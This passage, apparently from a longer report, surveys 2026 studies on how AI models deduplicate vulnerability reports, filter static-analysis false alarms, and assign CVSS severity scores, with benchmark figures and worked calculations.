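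In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such a judge can be. Their benchmark compares the bugs that AI agents find in 20 open-source projects with the bugs that maintainers later fixed, so they needed a way to match the two. It covers bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities. A lightweight filter first compares each pair's wording, code and line numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash then reads the remaining pairs and decides whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. In a test on 307 findings from three projects, experts had confirmed 67 matches among 17,177 possible pairs. The filter passed 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches, and the model's precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6%.

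That precision is impressive because true matches are rare. A judge that compared every pair, found all 67 true matches and wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated pairs would also produce about 171 false matches, for a precision of 28%. This is the same base-rate problem that affects false alarms, and it gets worse as the backlog grows, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of reports.

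*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing frontier models on security duplicates. In its benchmark, DeepBinary, AI agents look for flaws in core Windows components without the source code. A model then judges which reports are duplicates, using each report's explanation of the flaw and the crash records from four replays. It marks two reports as duplicates only if they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix would block both. The judge has to infer what the fix would be, because nobody applies one.

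Kim and colleagues tested this judge on 48 reports of ten flaws that were already patched. Reports of the same flaw often involved different Windows crashes, and grouping them by call stack would have produced 20 groups. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 recognized all 48 as duplicates in each of three rounds. But the test included no pairs of different flaws with similar crashes, so it measured only recall, and a judge that merged too readily could also have scored perfectly.

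The agents' new findings are a better test of the judge's precision. In the main experiment, human reviewers kept all 27 of its merges and added one it had missed. In a second experiment, they reversed 7 of its 70 merges and added seven others. Across both experiments, 90 of its 97 merges (93%) were correct. A maintainer who relied on the judge alone could have missed up to seven flaws.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for work on deduplicating crashes, vulnerability reports and AI findings found no public benchmark dedicated to scoring frontier models on this judgment, though one may exist elsewhere. A useful benchmark would need many look-alike pairs, such as the fatal width and the false palette length.

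### Many people running the same model

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says the curl project receives duplicates because several people run the same tools. Projects usually keep vulnerability reports private until a fix is out, so the second person to find a flaw can't see that someone has already reported it.

Models find some flaws far more consistently than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), Claude models scanned the same JavaScript code five times with the same prompt. They produced 158 distinct findings that matched those of the security company Snyk's own scanner, and 134 of these appeared in all five scans. Another 161 findings did not match, of which 80 appeared only once and 22 appeared every time. The unmatched findings presumably included both false alarms and flaws that the scanner had missed.

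Using a different model doesn't necessarily avoid duplicates. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on their 20 projects and got 27,737 findings, which merged into 7,472. Another model found one of the maintainers' bugs 87% of the time when Luna had found it in all nine of the runs they compared, and 5% of the time when Luna had found it in none of them.

The models' findings overlapped less in Windows. Kim and colleagues' seven models made 110 findings that still crashed a version nine months newer. These came from 70 distinct flaws, only 16 of which were found by more than one model. Running one model repeatedly produced more duplicates. Eleven runs of GPT-6 Sol with various analysis tools gave 324 such findings from 125 flaws.

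Suppose 50 people each run the same model once on the thumbnail library and report everything it finds. A flaw that the model finds in nine runs out of ten will produce about 45 reports, 44 of them duplicates. A flaw that it finds in one run out of 50 will produce one report on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none. If the maintainer mistakes that single report for a duplicate of the 45 because the crashes look alike, the rarer flaw stays in the library.

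## Rejecting false alarms

A new finding may still describe a flaw that does not exist. To check, a triager picks a place where outsiders can feed data into the program (the source), such as a web form or an uploaded file, and follows that data through the code to the dangerous operation in the finding (the sink). Along the way, the triager looks for anything that would make the data harmless, such as a length check, and decides whether it works against every input an attacker could send.

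Static analysis tools are good at finding paths from source to sink but often misjudge what happens in between. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain planted vulnerabilities. One program stores text from the user's request in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless text under another. It then looks up the harmless text and puts it into a command that runs on the server. Nothing the user sends can reach the command, but CodeQL and Semgrep both report a vulnerability because they do not track which key holds which text.

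A check can also look sound but fail. CVE-2025-54793 is a flaw in code that should redirect visitors only to pages on the same site. The code rejects obvious outside addresses but accepts any address that begins with two slashes, which browsers treat as a link to another site. In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) gave this code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts. With a simple prompt, the model assumed from the variable's name, "pathname", that it could hold only a file path, and called the code safe. With a more detailed prompt from a researcher who knew security, it worked through the patterns that define an internal address and found the flaw.

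### Proving a flaw and proving its absence

No test can prove that code is safe the way a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that confirming a bug takes a single run of the program that triggers it, while dismissing a warning means ruling out every run that could. Two Amazon scientists write in AWS's *The state of AI for security* that an exploit in an offense test either works or doesn't, but judging code safe "has no such oracle".

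Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bug in an Android audio driver. The driver copies a user's settings into a list with room for 16 entries. It first checks the number of entries requested and rejects any number above 16. Anyone who read only those lines would probably call the code safe. But the requested number is a 64-bit value that can be negative, and any negative number is below 16, so it passes the check. The driver then copies the number into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the last 32 bits, so −(2³² − 17) becomes 17 and the driver writes past the end of the list. An AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

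Some developers avoid false alarms by accepting only vulnerabilities they can prove. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) says that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real produces a very high rate of false positives. Dolan-Gavitt instead asks the model for evidence and checks it with non-AI code. This keeps out false alarms, but also any real flaw that the model cannot demonstrate.

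People who build tests of whether a system rejects false alarms can assume an alert is false unless someone has filed a CVE for it, or they can write the safe code themselves. The choice affects how to interpret the scores.

### A queue of scanner alerts

Feiglin and Dar built SASTBench to resemble the queue of alerts that a static analysis tool produces. Of its 2,737 entries, 299 (about 11%) are real flaws from CVE records published after February 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested. The other 2,438, which they treat as false, are alerts that Semgrep raised on the same projects. For each entry, the model receives the whole code repository, the location of the suspicious lines and the type of flaw, and answers "true positive" or "false positive".

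Because accuracy can mislead when most findings are false, Feiglin and Dar use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of mistake into account. It is 1 for a perfect triager and 0 for random guessing. The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the detailed prompt and tools for reading the code, had a precision of 0.169, a recall of 0.582 and an MCC of 0.148. Those scores imply roughly these counts:

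| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 174 | 125 | 299 |
| False alarm | 856 | 1,582 | 2,438 |
| Total | 1,030 | 1,707 | 2,737 |

The counts give an MCC of (174 × 1,582 − 856 × 125) / √(1,030 × 1,707 × 299 × 2,438), or about 0.15. The model shortened the queue by 62%, but it discarded 42% of the real flaws, and five in six of the remaining entries were false alarms. Deleting 1,707 entries at random would have lost about 186 real flaws, only about 60 more than the model lost.

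Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same kind of prompt kept more of the real flaws (72%), but its precision was only 14%. Qwen3 Coder and Llama 4 Maverick had MCCs slightly below zero. Tools made little difference. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an MCC of 0.084 when it could explore the repository and 0.072 when it saw only the flagged lines. The detailed prompt helped more than the tools, though Feiglin and Dar ran each configuration only once.

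Some alerts that SASTBench labels as false alarms are real flaws. *Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier*, a blog post by shmulc, an employee of the security company Apiiro, describes one in WeGIA, a PHP application that puts text from a web request straight into a database query. The flaw now has its own identifier, CVE-2025-53091. In a sample of 165 alerts, the blogger's corrections raised the number of real flaws from 15 to 19. If the same share of the benchmark's 2,438 false alarms were real, there would be about 65 more real flaws. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept all 65, its precision would have been only about 23%, so labeling errors on this scale would not explain its poor result.

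Another weakness of the data is that the real flaws and the false alarms come from different sources. Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers on the text of the entries to see whether superficial differences were enough to tell them apart. They describe the classifiers' success as limited, but the best one reached an MCC of 0.26 on 603 held-out entries, higher than any of the AI agents scored on the full set. A model trained on this data could therefore beat the published scores without learning to recognize a real flaw.

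Newer models appear to be better. On the sample of 165 alerts, Tencent's Hy3 had an MCC of 0.70 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had 0.62, using only the flagged code and its immediate surroundings. But shmulc rechecked only the 36 alerts where a model's answer differed from the dataset's label. This favors the models, because it can correct wrong labels that counted against a model, but not wrong labels that both models matched. The models are also recent enough that their training data may have included the 2025 CVE records. Still, on a separate set of 15 hand-checked alerts, the older Llama 3.3 70B scored about as low as the models in Feiglin and Dar's study, while GLM-5.2 had an MCC of 0.73. This suggests that some of the improvement is probably real.

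### Safe code that looks dangerous

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, released the Deception Benchmark in September 2026. Its safe samples contain a recognizable vulnerability pattern along with something that makes it harmless, such as a database query that keeps the user's text separate from the command. AWS generated the samples, tested them on frontier models, made them harder when the models got them right, and discarded those that remained easy. This process used tens of billions of tokens.

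Of the 14,822 samples, 9,695 count toward the score. In 6,988 of them, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small change in the code. In the other 2,707, the code is the same but the deployment differs. For example, a web server may fetch any address a user types in, which would let an attacker reach internal systems, but a network policy blocks that traffic. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* that the attack appears possible from the code alone, so the model has to take the surrounding protections into account.

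AWS had several reviewers check each sample's label independently. If they could not agree, AWS moved the sample to the unscored part of the benchmark instead of changing its label. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The procedure keeps wrong labels out, but it also removes the cases on which competent reviewers disagree, and real triage queues contain many of them.

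AWS tested 12 models with two styles of prompt, giving each model a single pass over the code without tools. The direct prompt asks whether the code is vulnerable. Proof-of-exploit prompting asks the model to support a verdict of "vulnerable" with a way to exploit the code. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | False positive rate, direct | False negative rate, direct | False positive rate, proof of exploit | False negative rate, proof of exploit |
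|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

AWS considers a model fit for production only if its false positive and false negative rates are both below 10%, and none of the 24 combinations of model and prompt met that standard. With the direct prompt, most models called nearly everything vulnerable. Mistral Large missed no real flaws, but only because it flagged almost all the code, including 99% of the safe code. With proof-of-exploit prompting, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B came close to the limit for false positives but dismissed at least a third of the real flaws.

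With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 60% to 78%, so it must have become better at telling safe code from vulnerable code, as well as more reluctant to report a flaw. Opus 5's accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%, and the prompt mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol flagged more safe code than GPT-5.4 under both prompts.

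These error rates are probably higher than the same models would have on ordinary code, because AWS removed the samples that frontier models found easy. The benchmark is better for comparing models than for predicting how many false alarms a particular company will see.

### What the error rates do to a queue

About half the samples in the Deception Benchmark are vulnerable, a far higher share than in most triage queues. Suppose that Opus 5, with proof-of-exploit prompting, reviews 1,000 findings of which only 100 are real. At a false negative rate of 16.8%, it keeps about 83 of the real flaws. At a false positive rate of 24.9%, it also keeps about 224 of the 900 false alarms. The maintainer receives 307 findings, of which 27% are real. To raise that share to 90% without losing more real flaws, the model would need a false positive rate of about 1%. Even if it met AWS's production standard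 of 10% for both error rates, only about 50% of the findings it kept would be real.

Different settings give the maintainer very different queues:

| Model and prompt | Findings kept | Real flaws kept (of 100) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 468 | 95 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 307 | 83 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 157 | 66 | 42% |

Which of these queues is best depends on how harmful a missed flaw is. Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, shares Ellis's view that a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. Sinanan-Singh's employer, the AI data company Appen, therefore ranks models by recall in its own benchmark. In the benchmark, 21 models tried to find 141 confirmed flaws in 41 web applications. None of the top five models by recall was in the top five by F1, a score that combines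 precision and recall. Mistral Medium 3.5 reported 586 findings. Some of the findings that matched no confirmed flaw could be real flaws that Appen's annotators missed, and the company is still checking them.

For a team that has time to check everything, the numbers support the argument. If each false alarm takes an hour to investigate, as Ellis estimated, then switching Opus 5 to the stricter prompt saves about 149 hours but misses about 12 more real flaws. That is roughly 13 hours saved for each additional flaw missed, and most teams would rather spend those hours than miss the flaw.

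A team with only 100 hours, checking one finding an hour in random order, would confirm about 20 real flaws from Opus 5's longer queue, 27 from the shorter one and 42 from GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 loses the most real flaws of the three, but this team would find about twice as many with it as with the direct prompt. When maintainers have more reports than they have time to check, time spent on false alarms can cause them to miss real bugs.

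### Agents with tools

A single pass without tools is an unusual way to do triage. A person would open other files, look up the configuration and perhaps run the program, and commercial products let models do the same. The AWS scientists say they left these aids out on purpose, to measure what the model itself understands, and that they have not tested systems that use them. They doubt such systems would close the gap, because they think agents have been shown to work mostly on offensive tasks, where an oracle confirms success, and that extra passes over safe code repeat the same judgment.

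Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects, using versions newer than the model's training data. Two people labeled 28 of the alerts real and 22 false. The model recognized 8 of the 22 false alarms from a single prompt, and 21 when it worked through SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search and read a repository step by step. Each set-up wrongly dismissed one real alert. When Xiong and Zhang put the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model again recognized only 8. The agent therefore benefited from the step-by-step search as well as from the extra code.

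The result is weaker evidence of security judgment, because at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were warnings about unused variables. The agent could dismiss such a warning by finding where the program used the variable. But the experiment shows that agents can collect facts that a single pass misses, which matters when a finding depends on another file.

Xiong and Zhang also tested agents on a much larger sample of the OWASP programs. Four static analysis tools had together flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the share of safe programs still flagged to 23% with a single prompt and to 6.3% with SWE-agent, which cost about 15 cents per program. The same agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 programs with real flaws, or 22%. At a base rate of 10%, these error rates would give a precision of about 58%, twice that of Opus 5 on AWS's harder samples.

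The agent's mistakes on real flaws depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Share of real flaws the agent dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Login cookie sent without protection | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the first three categories, the agent could follow user input from source to sink. An outdated hash function has no such path to follow, and whether it is dangerous depends on what it protects. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have dismissed the hashing alerts as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. A company that let the agent close alerts automatically would be fairly safe for SQL injection but would lose most of its warnings about weak hashing.

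Tests on real software showed the same conflict between rejecting false alarms and keeping real flaws. On 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent framework recognized 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share of any set-up in that test. But its other scores imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. DeepSeek Chat with the same framework kept every real flaw but recognized only 12 of 31 false alarms.

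Tools can also distract a model from the finding it should be judging. DeepSeek Chat raised fewer false alarms on the OWASP programs with a single prompt (11.2%) than with SWE-agent (13.1%). Xiong and Zhang looked at 145 programs where the single prompt was right and the agent was wrong. In every one, the agent had called a false alarm real, often because it had found a different problem, such as error messages that reveal details of the system. Some of those problems may have been real, but they had nothing to do with the alert.

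A less expensive alternative to an agent is to prepare the relevant code in advance. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gave models the path from source to sink that CodeQL reported, the code along that path, and a checklist for the type of flaw. On alerts from seven open-source Java projects, GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.621 with a basic prompt to 0.955. In this F1 score, unusually, recall is the share of false alarms recognized, and precision is the share of dismissed alerts that really were false. GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real flaws.

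The test had only 23 real flaws, so a model that usually missed one in ten could have kept them all by luck. The false alarms also lack variety, since 29 of the 35 came from two projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as the best model on the OWASP programs, with an F1 score of 0.910, but recognized only 8 of the 35 false alarms in the real projects. A good score on the OWASP programs is therefore weak evidence that a model can triage alerts from real projects.

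### Trusting the wrong reassurance

Seeing more code can make a model's verdict worse. When shmulc showed Hy3 only a small section of a program, the model correctly reported that the program would unpack a compressed file of any size, which lets an attacker fill the disk. When Hy3 could search the whole repository, it found a helper function called sanitizeArchivePath and changed its verdict to safe. The function's name suggests that it checks where the files go, which would not limit their size. GLM-5.2 made the same kind of mistake, dismissing a real command injection after it found a function called safeFilename.

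In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured this tendency in a controlled experiment. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and asked models from four companies to judge them with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing check existed or false warnings that an existing check was missing. Every false note had a true counterpart about the same operations, so Liu and Gao could tell how much of the change in the models' judgments came from the false content.

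False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. The models apparently checked warnings more carefully than assurances, but someone deciding whether to reject a finding needs the assurances checked more carefully.

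This can be reconciled with AWS's results, in which models overlooked real protections and classified safe code as vulnerable. AWS's models had to find the protection themselves, while Liu and Gao's had a note that it was there. A model that rarely works out what a check does could fail at both tasks.

Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. The instruction that worked best during development failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new functions. They got better results by having the model verify each note in a separate request and then showing it which notes had turned out to be false. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when false assurances were present. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

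### Leaving the decision to an analyzer

Li and colleagues go further and leave the decision to a program analyzer instead of the language model. Their system, EVIDENT, uses an analysis that tracks every value a variable could take and can therefore prove that certain errors are impossible. This analysis is too slow for an entire operating system kernel, but it works on a small piece of code if someone supplies the right context. EVIDENT has the model write a short program, called a harness, that sets up this context and runs the suspicious code. The analyzer, Frama-C/Eva, then determines whether the error can occur there.

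The model could still cause a wrong dismissal by writing a bad harness. In the audio driver, it might assume that the user's number lies between 0 and 16, the normal range. The analyzer would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the real driver has one. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness start with every value that the input's type allows, including negative ones, and checks that the harness covers the steps in the original warning. If any check fails or the analyzer cannot rule out the error, the warning stays in the queue.

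Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. With four different language models, it removed between 49% and 64% of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. With GPT-5.5, it left 98 warnings, 41% of them real. When GPT-5.5 made the decisions itself, it removed more false alarms and its overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher, but it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs. Comparing the two by accuracy alone would therefore favor the method that misses real bugs.

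EVIDENT comes closer than the other methods to an oracle for safe code, but its proof applies only to the harness. The checks catch common mistakes in the harness but cannot guarantee that the harness includes every route to the bug. The method also needs an error that an analyzer can define exactly, such as writing past the end of a list, so it cannot judge an outdated hash function, the type of flaw that Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed most often.

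## Rating severity

Once a finding is known to be new and real, a team must decide when to fix it, and most teams start with its severity. A severity rating covers the harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it, but not how likely that is. Tools such as SSVC and the forecasting system EPSS address likelihood. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains the CVSS severity scores, warns against using them to measure risk, but people do so anyway. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work, 59% of whom used it to decide which flaws to fix first.

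### From eight answers to one number

Under CVSS version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a flaw, called base metrics. Most answers carry a fixed weight, which Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, set out as follows:

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
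| Attack complexity (AC) | Does the attack depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Does another person have to do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged, changed |
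| Confidentiality (C) | How much can the attacker read? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker knock the component out? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

When the scope is unchanged, the formula has two parts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

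The score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. Exploitability here means only how easy the attack is in general, not whether it would work in a particular deployment. A different version of the formula applies when the scope is changed, and it usually gives a higher score.

If anyone can attack a flaw over the network, with no login and no help from a victim, and the attack gives them full control, the flaw's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs an administrator's account, the weight for privileges required drops from 0.85 to 0.27 and exploitability drops to 1.23. The sum is then 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2.

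CVSS calls scores from 9.0 up critical, from 7.0 high, from 4.0 medium and from 0.1 low. A rater who fails to notice that the faulty page belongs to the administrator's control panel would therefore call a high-severity flaw critical. Most other single changes to the 9.8 flaw also take it out of the critical level:

| One answer changed | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: changed | 10.0 | Critical |
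| Availability: none | 9.1 | Critical |
| Privileges required: low | 8.8 | High |
| User interaction: required | 8.8 | High |
| Attack vector: local | 8.4 | High |
| Attack complexity: high | 8.1 | High |
| Privileges required: high | 7.2 | High |
| Attack vector: physical | 6.8 | Medium |

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, and NIST, the US standards agency, supports it in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), its public catalogue of software flaws. Version 4.0 drops scope and rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. It distinguishes a victim who only has to visit a page from one who has to click through a warning, and adds a question about whether the target must be in a particular state, such as an unusual configuration. Instead of using a formula, it sorts combinations of answers into groups that experts ranked by severity, then takes the score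 from a table and adjusts it slightly. The flaw from the worked example scores 9.3, or 8.6 if the attacker needs an administrator's account, so a rater who overlooks that requirement still calls a high-severity flaw critical. The studies of AI severity ratings discussed below all use version 3.1.

### How far experts agree

CVSS is supposed to give a flaw the same score whoever rates it. Wunder and colleagues tested this by giving each of their 196 participants written descriptions of four flaws. They focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, the metrics that experienced raters had told them cause the most arguments.

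For a Chrome flaw that a malicious web page could trigger, about 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local", since the faulty code runs on the victim's own computer. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose "local" and 40% "network". FIRST's own examples give the majority answer in both cases. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw where the researchers examined it, and one participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to getting 10 coin tosses.

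These disagreements can change a flaw's severity level. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a malicious script on a website, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Participants split 58% to 42% on whether opening the page counts as user interaction. Suppose the attacker needs no login and the script does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. Raters who disagree only on user interaction and scope could score the flaw 5.4, 6.1 or 6.5, which are medium, or 7.2, which is high.

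Raters often disagree with themselves, too. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

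The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a stricter test. Three of the office's security specialists divided up a random sample of flaws, with two assigned to rate each one. The two specialists gave the same eight answers for only 8 of the 69 flaws they managed to rate (12%). The office also tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent.

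If two raters agreed on each answer 76% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would match on all eight answers only about 12% of the time. NIST objected that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. The training and checking probably do make NIST more consistent, but its analysts must also be learning NIST's way of settling questions that the CVSS documents leave open.

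A model's severity rating can differ from the published score and still be defensible. If 70% of experts choose one answer and 30% another, a benchmark whose answer key comes from one randomly chosen expert will mark the majority answer wrong 30% of the time.

### Who assigns the published scores

Until recently, NIST tried to score every CVE itself, even if the submitter had already supplied a score. NIST argued that submitters might be biased. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General replied that NIST had produced no evidence of bias and that a vendor may know facts about its product that NIST's analysts cannot see. Both arguments are plausible, since a vendor benefits from a low score but also knows whether the faulty function is behind a login.

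On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) changed how it chooses which CVEs to enrich with details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. According to Security Magazine, it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST labels the rest "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one, though anyone can request one by email. It moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

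NIST blamed the volume of CVEs. It enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, a record. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. NIST has begun building a system of AI agents to help with enrichment, and it planned to present early results at a webinar in September (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). It also asked the public for advice on modernizing the database, including whether current severity scoring systems are good enough for an environment shaped by AI (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

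The new policy also affects benchmarks of severity rating, which have mostly taken their answers from public databases. Fewer CVEs will now have two official scores, so benchmark builders will find it harder to tell which scores are disputed.

### Language models and finished descriptions

Jafarikhah and colleagues ran the largest test of general-purpose language models on this task. They showed six models two worked examples each, then asked them to rate the eight metrics for more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019, using the CVEs' text descriptions. They took the correct answers from the CVE Program's list. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

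| Metric | Baseline | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Attack vector | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| User interaction | 63% | 75% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 69% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 56% | 76% |
| Integrity | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| Availability | 40% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-5 was the best model on every metric except attack vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly ahead. The high accuracy on attack complexity is weak evidence of skill, because 84% of the CVEs had the same answer, "low", and five of the six models did worse than always answering "low" would have. The models did much better relative to the baseline on integrity, where GPT-5 was correct about twice as often.

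GPT-5 averaged 79% across the eight metrics. That is close to the 76% agreement per metric implied by the inspector general's test, so GPT-5 may match the published answers about as often as one specialist matches another. The comparison is rough because the flaws and raters were different. If GPT-5's mistakes were unrelated, it would get all eight metrics right on about 15% of CVEs. The true figure is probably higher, since a vague description is likely to cause several mistakes at once.

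The six models often got the same CVEs wrong. On 28.7% of the CVEs, all six misjudged availability. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained further classifiers to combine the six sets of answers, but this raised average accuracy only from 78.55% to 79.54%. They attribute this to missing information in the descriptions. In some of the shared errors, the published answer may also be the outlier.

CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark of threat-intelligence tasks, includes a similar test with 1,000 CVE descriptions. Its error measure is the average gap in points between the official score and the score calculated from a model's eight answers. This is useful for someone who will sort a queue by score, but it can hide mistakes in individual answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows one flaw, in the ged component, that lets an attacker who already has system privileges crash a device. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed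 the effects, answering that the attacker could alter data but not affect availability. CVSS gives integrity and availability the same weight, so the score is 4.4 either way and the measured error would be zero. Llama 3 70B marked both as high, which gives 6.0, an error of 1.6 points.

In the same example, the finished description already contains much of the information needed to rate severity. The phrases "local denial of service", "System execution privileges needed" and "User interaction is not needed" settle the attack vector, privileges required, user interaction and availability. Another example, about a Tenda router, opens with the statement that the flaw "was classified as critical", and four of the five models gave the official answer, which works out to a score of 9.8.

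*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) tests how well severity can be predicted from a CVE's description alone. It compares a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, with a much simpler statistical classifier that counts words and pairs of words. Both were trained on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested on 36,325 from 2024, using NIST's scores as the correct answers. The language model got the severity level right for 69.9% of CVEs and the word-counter for 67.1%. They matched NIST on all eight CVSS base metrics for 48.8% and 44.1% of CVEs, respectively.

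Those rates are about four times the 12% at which the inspector general's specialists matched each other. A program that counts words has probably learned which phrases go with which scores at NIST, and is unlikely to understand vulnerabilities better than a security specialist. Matching NIST's scores would help clear its backlog, where the aim is to score flaws as NIST's analysts would have, but it is weak evidence that a model can judge how much harm a flaw would do.

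### Why the scores run high

Dixit and colleagues' language model scored 20.0% of the CVEs at 9.8, while NIST gave that score to 10.5%. The model rated 7,568 flaws critical, and NIST rated 4,800 critical. Only 48.7% of the model's critical ratings matched NIST's. A team that worked through the model's critical list first would have handled about 3,900 flaws that NIST did not rate critical, and the list would still have left out about 1,100 that NIST rated critical.

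The model's score often differs from NIST's because the description leaves out a detail. For CVE-2024-0003, the model gave 9.8 and NIST gave 7.2, the same two scores as in the worked example above. The description mentions a "malicious user" and an "administrative service". NIST apparently concluded that the attacker would need administrator access, while the model took "malicious user" to mean anyone. The other seven answers matched. Among CVEs where the model got exactly one answer wrong, that answer was privileges required 38% of the time. The model also gave CVE-2024-0008 a score of 9.8. NIST gave it 8.8 because it decided that a victim had to take part, although the description doesn't mention one.

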